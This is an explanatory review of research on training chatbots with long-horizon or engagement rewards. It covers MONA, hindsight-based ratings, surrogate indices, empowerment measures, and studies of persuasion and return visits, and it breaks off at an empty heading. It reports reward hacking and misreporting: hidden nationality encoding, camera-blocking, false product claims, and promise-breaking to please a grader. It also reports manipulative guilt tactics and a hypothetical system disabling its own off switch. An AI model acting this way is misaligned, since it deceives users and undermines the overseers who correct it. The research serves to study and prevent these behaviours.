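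Real conversations suggest which chatbot behaviors a reward for longer use might strengthen. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users were caught up in delusions. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. People who were already absorbed may have prompted these messages, so the study does not show that the messages prolonged the conversations. Training that rewards signs of a long conversation could still reinforce them.

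### Letting an overseer look ahead

If training ignores everything after the current reply, it also ignores whether the shop owner can write her own formula in April. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to keep some foresight. In "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the system trains on one step at a time, and an overseer scores each step for its expected long-run value.

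Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the present reward plus the discounted rewards expected later. For an action *a* in state *s*ᵢ, MONA replaces those later rewards with a judgement made now:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a model or a research team, as long as the approval does not depend on what actually happens after the action.

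The shop owner's rater gave the bare formula 0.9 and the explained formula 0.7. An overseer who expects her to need another formula next month might add 0.1 for the bare one and 0.5 for the explained one. The totals become 1.0 and 1.2, so training favours the explanation without waiting for April. If the chatbot tells her that spreadsheets are beyond her, any extra visits that follow don't count towards the score for that reply. The remark would raise the score only if the rater or the overseer approved of it.

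Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.
- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Under MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
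- A program on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera with a box and score twice. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box, as intended.

In each setting, ordinary training led the model to take an early action that made a later reward easier to get, much as converting Bob makes his later scores easier to get. MONA removed the reason to take that early action, without anyone having to detect the cheating. But none of the tests involved a human user. Two had only two steps, and the third took place on a simple grid.

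The overseer must be able to recognise good teaching in advance. Mixed practice looks worse than practising one kind of problem at a time, and most learners misjudge which taught them more. An overseer who made the same mistake would approve the worse lesson, and the chatbot would never learn otherwise, because the results of next week's test could not change that approval. An overseer who knew the research could approve mixed practice. But if the chatbot happened on a teaching method that worked better than any expert expected, MONA would give the chatbot no reason to use it again. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, and give the example of a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder.

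The method can still work when predictions are moderately wrong. In the grid experiment, the researchers added errors to the approval and let the program count a few steps of real reward. As the approval got worse, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, some horizons produced good performance without cheating. A developer that trusted its teaching experts less would have to rely more on later results and accept more risk of manipulation.

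Using later results to improve the approval can bring the original problem back. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the model in training once again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. This makes it harder to combine MONA with follow-up surveys. If developers score a chatbot's replies by how its own users turned out, the approval starts to reward whatever produced those outcomes, including any influence on the users. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends the grid experiment, treats how much outcome information approval can safely include as an open problem.

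An overseer who judged the change in Bob by forecasting his future ratings would correctly expect them to rise after his conversion, and would approve of the conversion. But higher ratings don't show that the change is good for Bob, so the overseer has to consider that separately.

MONA cannot prevent cheating that is rewarded within one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A chatbot could still flatter a user in a single reply, or persuade the overseer that a bad reply will help. The researchers intended MONA for systems whose plans people could no longer understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring would probably catch cheating before it did serious damage.

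### How much slow influence changes people

The argument for short horizons would matter less if chatbots could barely change people over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

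Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions normally vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert shift is equivalent to 1 percentage point and the open one to 21.

A likelier explanation than secrecy for the covert version's weakness is that people seldom raise an economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert arguments were rare and scattered, while the open conversation focused on the policy. Secrecy itself probably did not weaken the covert version. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive, with an estimated reduction on all 60 of the British policy issues it tested.

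Large effects from one conversation also tend to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. If a changed view lasts only briefly, a system has less time to gain enough from the change to make it worthwhile. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world.

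This evidence counts against the idea that a chatbot can gradually talk most of its users into new political views just by being available for weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a system that training has optimised to influence people. The covert chatbot followed a fixed plan and did not learn from thousands of users which arguments worked, or on whom. It also waited for the topic to come up, whereas a system rewarded for changing opinions could learn to raise the topic itself and hold the open conversation that worked much better. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reply that chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. This does limit a chatbot's influence, but some people would choose to have them.

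An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If the average answer to a yes-or-no question shifts by one percentage point, a net of about one person in a hundred changed sides. This could happen if 2% of users were highly susceptible, half of them switched and nobody else did. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained singled out a group of that size.

Political opinions may also be harder to change than the beliefs that most affect whether someone depends on a chatbot. People hear about economic policy from friends, newspapers and opposing parties. Fewer people challenge the shop owner's belief that she is no good with spreadsheets, and she may bring it up with the chatbot every week.

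## The case for changing what is measured, not how far ahead

Rewarding a chatbot for return visits favours discouraging the shop owner from learning spreadsheets, and counting visits over a longer period strengthens that effect. If the reward instead depended on whether she could write a formula on her own, discouraging her would lower it, whether she was tested after a month or a year. The choice of measure therefore determines whether training favours discouraging her, while the time horizon only affects how strongly.

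The third group generalises from cases like this one, arguing that developers should first choose an outcome that a chatbot can't easily raise by manipulating users or making them dependent, and then decide how long to wait before measuring it. To make that case, the group needs a better outcome to measure and a way to link it to what the chatbot did.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers used to give conflicting advice about how far ahead a system should look. Some recommended short horizons so that systems would have no reason to influence people. Others described systems that gain from influencing people within a single step, or that stop gaining from it once they look further ahead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

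A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, including both teaching and manipulation, because some kinds take many steps. It also makes influence more worthwhile, because the system has more time to recover an initial loss such as Bob's −100. But it can also reveal the long-term harm of influence, if that harm eventually lowers the score.

Their example of a hidden cost is a recommender that can offer clickbait. The user responds well at first, then loses faith in the recommendations and responds less to all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting user gives 5 points to each good recommendation, 8 to the first piece of clickbait, and 2 to every recommendation after that. The table compares this user with Bob and shows how much extra reward the system gets over each horizon by choosing the harmful option.

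| Horizon in steps | Extra reward for clickbait | Extra reward for converting Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 100 |
| 10 | −24 | 800 |

A longer horizon stops the system from offering clickbait but leads it to convert Bob. A user disillusioned by clickbait gives fewer points than before, so offering it eventually lowers the recommender's total score. Bob gives more points after his conversion, so converting him raises the total. A longer horizon therefore helps only if the harm lowers the score that the developer measures.

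Carroll and colleagues conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. They add that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### What longer experiments have found

Real products have shown the clickbait pattern. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking of posts for a randomly chosen group of users. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The checks against clickbait and ad farms mattered most. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after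 three months.

Such reversals are rare, however. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider them a common problem, and thought published work exaggerates their frequency because they make interesting reading. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment whose clear early result later became a clear result in the opposite direction, and found none. The evidence has gaps, since companies rarely publish it and tend to stop experiments that start very badly. But it suggests that when a company measures activity, waiting longer seldom changes which version wins.

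Supporters of longer horizons can point to the experiment on the volumes of solids, where a week's delay reversed the ranking of two teaching methods even though the researchers counted solved problems both times. The experiment shows that the horizon can matter, but also that choosing a horizon overlaps with choosing what to measure. A test a week after the lesson measures what the learner has retained, which no test during the lesson can do, so a developer who wants to measure retained skill has to wait. The delay is useful there because it reveals a different outcome, whereas counting visits for a year instead of a month only measures more of the same one.

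### Rewarding what people are able to do

One family of proposals rewards a system for what people become able to do, whatever they choose to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a measure called empowerment, meaning how much a person's present action affects the states that follow. A working light switch can give its user one bit of empowerment, because the user can decide whether the room is lit or dark, while a broken switch gives none. The method trains an assistant to increase the person's total empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less, for instance by moving an obstacle out of the person's way.

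The assistant does not have to work out what the person wants, and it has no user rating to inflate. It outperformed earlier methods on simple benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising empowerment guarantees people a minimum average level of success at their own goals. One assumption is that these goals are spread evenly over every state the world could be in. Another is that the horizon is long enough, so the new measure does not remove the need to look ahead.

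Empowerment in this sense counts effects without mentioning goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure a person's power by the range of goals that the person could reach. They avoid estimating anyone's actual goals, because people's preferences change and behaviour does not reveal them uniquely. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised measure from a list of properties that it ought to have. For one person, it is

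$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^2$$

Here *s* is the person's situation, *g* runs over all the goals they might have, and *C*_g(*s*) is the chance that they would reach goal *g* if they tried, reduced a little for any delay. Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose among four outcomes, each with a 50% chance of success, has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The general formula allows other exponents above 1, but the paper argues that 2 is a natural choice.

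Suppose the shop owner might want any of four spreadsheet reports. Ignoring the reduction for delay, her power with the chatbot is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because she can get all four reports whether or not she has learned anything. Without the chatbot, she keeps about 1.4 bits if she has had lessons and succeeds at each report 80% of the time, but none if she has always received answers and can produce only one of the reports herself. A system that plans as if it will always be available would therefore assign no value to teaching her. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might at any time start acting at random or even against people's power, which would give lessons some value as insurance.

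One objection is that more options need not mean more benefit. An owner who has asked her bank to block gambling payments has fewer options and prefers it that way. Someone who wants only the March total gains nothing from being able to produce three other reports, yet the formula counts every goal equally. People can also have too many options to choose well. The formula partly accounts for this, because a confused person is less likely to reach any given goal. Under the paper's model of human error, someone who chooses correctly between two options nine times out of ten has the most power with about eight options, because beyond that mistakes outweigh the added choice.

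Heitzig and Potham propose that a system could learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight. This would answer the complaint about unwanted reports, but it could bring Bob's problem back, because if the weights follow the owner's current goals, a chatbot can raise its score by persuading her to want things that are easy to get. Even without such weights, they expect some unwelcome behaviour. Their system might give people false beliefs about what others will do if correct beliefs would make those people less able to reach their own goals. In most of the cases they analyse, it would also disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would take away the power that its help gives people.

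These measures have mostly been studied in theory and in small simulated worlds. To use them, a chatbot company would need a list of goals and an estimate of each user's chance of reaching them. A test taken without help can provide a crude estimate. Such a test is practical, and researchers who train tutor models already use tests after the lesson in this way.

### Judging with hindsight

Other proposals keep the user's judgement as the reward but change what the user knows when giving it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's own words influence that guess, so training on the rating rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's hopes, even if the product then disappoints.

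Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome first. In the main experiment it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them.
2. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none.
3. A second language model simulates what happens next, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
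4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes, knowing how both turned out, and the developer trains the chatbot on the preference.

The outcome in step 3 depends on the product, not on how the chatbot described it. The simulation may still be wrong, but exaggerating cannot improve the simulated outcome, so the chatbot has no incentive to exaggerate.

As chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation where no product had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

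The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two chatbots, one trained with hindsight and the other without. Participants gave one rating before they learned whether their purchase met the requirement and another afterwards. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
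| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Raters could tell the chatbots apart by looking one step further, to the product itself, without months of data.

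The experiment suits the method unusually well, because the customer's requirement stays fixed and anyone can check whether a television meets it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer processes with many stages. Lessons are also harder to simulate because what the owner can do in April depends on what the chatbot told her in March. A simulator would have to read the conversation to predict what she can do, and the chatbot could then learn to write explanations that improve the prediction without helping her learn.

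A deeper objection is that the conversation may have changed the person who later judges it. Carroll and colleagues analyse an objective they call final reward, in which the user's last cognitive state scores every step. In their view, this gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. In Bob's case, his initial −100 protected him at a horizon of one step. But if the converted Bob scores the whole episode, he gives +100 even to the conspiracy theory that converted him. The system then gains by converting him at every horizon, and over ten steps it earns 1,000 points instead of 800.

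A user's later judgement can therefore be better informed, but it can also be corrupted if the chatbot has changed how the user judges. The television buyers learned a fact and kept their requirement. A user who says after three months that the chatbot was right to advise against seeing old friends may have learned something about those friends, or may have come to share the chatbot's view of them. A developer could write down the user's requirement before the conversation and judge the outcome against that. This would work for televisions, but it would hold people to wishes they have since had good reason to give up.

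### How many people it takes to see a benefit

Even a perfect measure of later benefit is of little use if nobody can tell what caused the benefit. The owner's unaided score in April depends on much besides the chatbot. A randomised experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people to two large groups and giving each group a different version of the chatbot. The other causes then average out, and the remaining difference between the groups comes from the chatbot.

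The required size of the groups depends on the size of the effect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing two averages. If *d* is the true difference, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{16}{d^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose that scores on the April test have a standard deviation of 20 points:

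| What the developer compares | Effect in standard deviations | Effect in test points | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two very different ways of helping | 0.15 | 3 | about 710 |
| Two similar versions of a chatbot | 0.05 | 1 | 6,400 |
| One reply, given or withheld | 0.001 | 0.02 | 16 million |

The descriptions in the first column are illustrative, and a developer has to guess the effect before running the experiment. The required sample size depends heavily on that guess. *Sample size calculations* applies the same rule to blood-pressure trials and gets anything from 75 to 4,624 people per group, depending on which earlier trial supplies the numbers. The developer also needs to recruit more people if some can't be reached later. If only one user in five takes the April test, detecting an effect of 0.15 requires starting with about 3,600 people per group. Recruiting more people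 will not help if those who gave up on spreadsheets are also the ones who skip the test.

Large companies can run the first two comparisons. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, but at least seven platforms have tested single features for more than three months. Companies with this capacity can also test whether explaining formulas to users helps them in April.

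A chatbot with a billion users has enough people to test a single reply, but 32 million of them would have to reach the same point in the same conversation, so that half could receive the reply and half not. Each of the chatbot's other replies would need its own experiment.

Measuring the combined effect of many replies takes far fewer people than measuring the effect of one. If a new policy changes 150 replies per user and the changes add 0.001 each, the total effect is 0.15. The developer then needs 710 people per group to detect it, instead of 16 million. But the developer can't tell from the total which changes helped. If 100 of them were worth 0.002 each and the other 50 were worth −0.001 each, the total would still be 0.15, and the developer would adopt the harmful changes along with the rest.

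A randomised comparison can therefore measure the effect of a whole policy, but rarely that of a single reply. Some useful policies are narrow, such as "explain a formula the second time a user asks for it", and a developer can test those one at a time. The findings could guide the people or models that score single replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs far more frequent feedback than these comparisons provide, so a developer who wants to train directly on the April score needs a way to predict it.

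### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists have a method for this, which *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. It combines two sets of data. The first comes from past users and includes both early and late outcomes, such as scores on a quiz after one week and on a test in April. The second comes from a new experiment and includes which chatbot each person received and their quiz score, but the April test has not yet been taken. The developer uses the first set to learn how quiz scores predict April scores, then calculates a predicted April score, called the surrogate index, for each person in the experiment.

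Suppose that among past users, each extra point on the quiz was associated with 0.6 extra points in April. If the new chatbot raises quiz scores by 5 points, the predicted benefit in April is 3 points. With several early measures, the simplest version multiplies the chatbot's effect on each measure by that measure's weight and adds the results into an index. A reward based on this index is available after a week but predicts an outcome months away, so the developer can target the later outcome without a long wait.

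Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of early data, they came close to the programme's true effect on employment over nine years, and their estimate was more precise than one made by waiting for the nine-year results.

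The method assumes surrogacy, meaning that the early measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome. If two users have the same quiz score and background, knowing which chatbot they used must not help the developer predict their April results. The assumption could fail if lessons gave the owner the confidence to practise alone, which the quiz does not measure, and the index would then be too low. It could also fail if the chatbot drilled her on the quiz questions, and the index would then predict a 3-point gain in April when she gains none.

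A second assumption, comparability, is that early outcomes predict late ones in the new experiment just as they did in the old data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both assumptions require a constant relationship between early and late outcomes. For surrogacy, it must be the same with and without the treatment, and for comparability, it must be the same in the old and new data.

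Hidden causes can also create misleading correlations. People with more free time may use a product more in both the first week and the sixth month, so early use would predict later use even if it didn't cause it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises early engagement but lowers later retention. Another difficulty with chatbots is that the treatment continues after the early measurement. If someone uses the new version every day from January to April, the one-week quiz cannot capture the effect of the remaining weeks.

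Businesses nevertheless find simple versions useful. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days, and reached the same statistical conclusion as with the full data about 95% of the time. Most of the experiments had no clear effect, which makes agreement easier. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the prediction, 79% also passed the 63-day test, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed. None of the changes selected this way was clearly harmful in the full data. But predicting a skill from a quiz is far harder, because the early and late outcomes at Netflix were the same quantity measured for different lengths of time.

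Using an index to evaluate a chatbot is also safer than training the chatbot to raise it. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases. If the company then tries a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise but purchases do not. A workshop participant described a similar failure with engagement on day 7, which had predicted engagement on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would then stop predicting day-60 engagement. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward, so it would tend to find such tricks without anyone intending them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that developers still need some long experiments to check that an index works.

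### When a model learns what the grader wants

A chatbot may also learn that something is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and left out safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, that rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

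The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed would earn reward. Across a wider set of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, although the trend varied by task.

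The experiments used coding tasks and beliefs planted by the researchers, and nobody was trying to learn from the model. The results do not show that a chatbot trained on an unaided test would cheat its pupils, but they give a reason to expect that more training can make a model adapt to the test itself. Such a tutor would teach formulas thoroughly if it predicted thorough questions, and would drill the likely questions if it predicted the same ones each time. Its pupils could score equally well in both cases, much as homework scores can rise while exam scores fall.

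Højmark and colleagues warn that varied training may not solve this, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward scores as well as one that does what its developers intend. A developer can keep some tests out of training and use them only as a check, with new questions and tasks that were never graded in training. This works only if the results influence neither the training nor the choice of which version to release.

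## Does coming back show that a user was helped?

Return visits are the easiest later outcome to measure, because a company's servers log them automatically and nobody has to take a test. OpenAI treats them as evidence of usefulness, but in the spreadsheet example, the shop owner who never learned her formulas came back five times as often as the one who did. There is still a good argument that returning indicates benefit, based on when people decide whether to return.

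During a conversation, the owner may carry on just because the next reply is already on her screen. A week later, she is away from the product, has other things to do, and knows whether last week's total was right. Her decision to open the chatbot again should therefore reflect her considered judgement better than the length of her last session does.

Usage data suggest that coming back is some evidence that a user was satisfied, though satisfied users were not always helped. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of an assistant for software developers, people whose early messages had a more positive tone were more likely to return. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that first-time users who gave a thumbs-up were likely to return,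 while an action that suggests frustration was associated with not returning.

### Deciding to visit and deciding to stay

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model in which different parts of the same person decide whether to visit a product and whether to continue using it. They call the reflective part system 2 and the impulsive part system 1. Their user scrolls through posts or videos, but an item could equally be a chatbot's reply. A session works as follows:

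1. Before the visit, system 2 estimates what the whole session will be worth, including any part that system 1 will control. The user stays away if the estimate is negative.
2. While she is interested, each item gives her an average value of v̄. After each item she remains interested with probability *q*, which sets the span of her interest. Once it ends, further items give her nothing.
3. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, which the paper calls "moreishness", and she then continues automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides, and she leaves if her interest has ended.
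4. Every item costs her *W*, the outside option, which is the value of what she would have done with the time instead.

The expected value of the session to the user, 𝔼[*S*], and its expected length in items, 𝔼[*T*], are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\max\left(\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\;0\right)\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

She stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains v̄ − *W* from each. She then consumes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on impulse and loses *W* on each. The formula takes the maximum with zero because a user who foresees a loss does not visit, so her session length is also zero.

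Two products can have sessions of the same length and opposite value. In this invented case, v̄ is 2 and *W* is 1 for both:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Span, *q* | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness, *p* | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Items while interested | 8 | 2 |
| Items on impulse | 2 | 8 |
| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the session to the user | 8 − 2 = +6 | 2 − 8 = −6 |

A company that records only session length cannot tell these products apart. It could if it also asked users in a survey how long they had wanted to stay, because users of A would say eight items and users of B would say two.

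Return visits could also distinguish A from B. The −6 is the value of a session with B before the formula applies its floor of zero, so anyone who foresees that loss never opens B. B's ten-item sessions must come from people who do not yet know the product or who reach it through a friend's link. People who have tried both return only to A. In this model, then, the defence of return visits is correct, because a user who comes back does not expect to lose by it.

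A return visit does not show how much she gains, however. Suppose the company behind A changes only the moreishness of its content:

| Moreishness, *p* | Session length | Value to the user | Does she come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 2/3 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 4/5 | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| 8/9 | 16 | 0 | Yes |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 | No |

As moreishness rises to 8/9, sessions double in length and the user keeps coming back, but the product's value to her falls to zero. A small further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with exactly zero value.

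With many users, the warning comes earlier because those with better outside options leave first. If outside options in the example range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, everyone visits when moreishness is 0, but only half do when it is 8/9. The paper therefore recommends tracking how many people use a product as well as how long they stay. This warning only appears if some users have a better option. If nobody's outside option is worth more than 1, nobody leaves at a moreishness of 8/9, even though everyone gains less than before.

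Longer use can be a misleading sign that a user was helped, even when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Similarly, if a chatbot spread a single formula over ten messages, the shop owner would still come back as long as the formula was worth the trouble.

### Separating usefulness from momentary pull

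A yes-or-no decision to visit is a crude measure, so Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of returns. They assume that useful sessions keep bringing people back for a long time, while the pull of merely moreish content fades quickly. For one user, the rate of visits at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-t')}+\alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right]$$

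Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past sessions, and the sum runs over all earlier visits, at times *t*′. Each session triggers an average of α₁ further visits through momentary pull and α₂ through usefulness. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades, and the model requires β₁ to be larger. Statisticians call this kind of model a Hawkes process and also use it for earthquakes, which can trigger further earthquakes.

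Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. One session triggers 0.4 further visits through momentary pull, and another triggers 0.4 through usefulness. A company that counts returns over a month sees no difference. But 98% of the visits from momentary pull come within a day, compared with 63% of those from usefulness, so the company can tell the sessions apart by when people return.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind determine all the quantities in the equation. If the content on offer stays the same for a while, the extra visits after a session follow the sum of two fading curves. If the curves fade at different rates, this sum can be split in only one way, which gives β₁ and β₂. The content of sessions also varies, and the platform knows the features of each item, so it can work out which features bring this user back briefly and which have a lasting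 effect. It then recommends items for their lasting effect alone.

The proposed platform uses return visits to estimate what is useful, but does not try to maximise them. The paper warns that a platform could also gain daily users with content tempting enough in the moment to keep people coming back. A chatbot trained directly on return visits could increase them in the same way.

The team tested the method only on simulated users. It recovered the true preferences when the two effects faded at clearly different rates, but failed to separate the effects when the rates were equal. It also needed a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten sessions a day. The paper suggests pooling data from people who behave alike.

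Even with unlimited data, the model can only separate fast effects from slow ones. It assumes that the slow ones are good, so it would count a habit that took months to fade as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they accept that someone may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They still expect return visits to be a better guide on average than clicks or viewing time, even if the model is only roughly right.

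Another difficulty in applying the model to a chatbot is that neither α can be negative, so in the model a session can never make later visits less likely. If a lesson in March ends the shop owner's need for help, the model scores the lesson as having little use because it triggered no later visits.

### Other reasons for coming back

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, note that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Chatbots add at least two more reasons, saved history and unfinished problems. Each of the five can bring back someone whom the last session did not help:

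- Out of habit, the owner opens the chatbot with her morning coffee because she did so yesterday. She makes no cool judgement about whether it is worth it.
- Under compulsion, she comes back although she would rather not.
- If she has no alternative, a poor chatbot only has to be better than nothing. Her accountant may have retired, or her supplier may take orders only through one company's assistant.
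- Her saved history makes leaving costly. A rival chatbot may be better, but she would have to explain two years of accounts to it.
- If the last answer failed, she has to come back because her problem is still there.

People can come to want an AI more while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked people who talked repeatedly with an AI system, measuring how much they liked it and, as a sign of wanting, how distressed they felt at being separated from it. Both measures rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 23.0% came to want the AI more but like it less, and 13.8% came to like it more without wanting it more. If wanting brings people back, a count of visits would rank the 23.0% who liked the AI less above the 13.8% who only liked it more.

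People with an unsolved problem keep returning to a chatbot only for a while. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that errors alone did not drive undergraduates away, and that a breakdown could make them more involved while they were still trying to repair the conversation. They stopped returning when ChatGPT kept apologising without producing a correct fix. A developer who checked return visits after a week might therefore count a failure as a success and notice the mistake only later.

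Chatbots can also directly influence a user's decision to return. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, including cliffhangers, loose ends such as a promise to discuss something next time, and guilt-inducing lines such as "I thought you forgot about me". The case for treating return visits as a sign of help assumes that people judge a product coolly when they are away from it, but these tactics are designed to influence them during that time, for example by making them feel guilty about neglecting the chatbot.

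A more detailed test involved Ash, the mental-health chatbot whose developers say users must come back to benefit clinically. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* compared different rewards in simulated conversations, using a separate model to predict whether each user would come back. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised predicted retention 95% as much as the developers' preferred reward, which combined 26 signals. Rewarding signs of therapeutic progress, such as a new insight, barely changed predicted retention.

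Users also wrote shorter messages to the policies that aimed at agreement and similar signals. They mentioned less distress, but the developers thought this was because they said less rather than because they felt better. The developers use the other signals to stop the chatbot from raising retention in this way. In a live test, their combined reward increased both retention and signs of therapeutic progress. In the simulations, however, a reward for retention alone would have done little to favor therapy over agreement.

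### When success ends the visits

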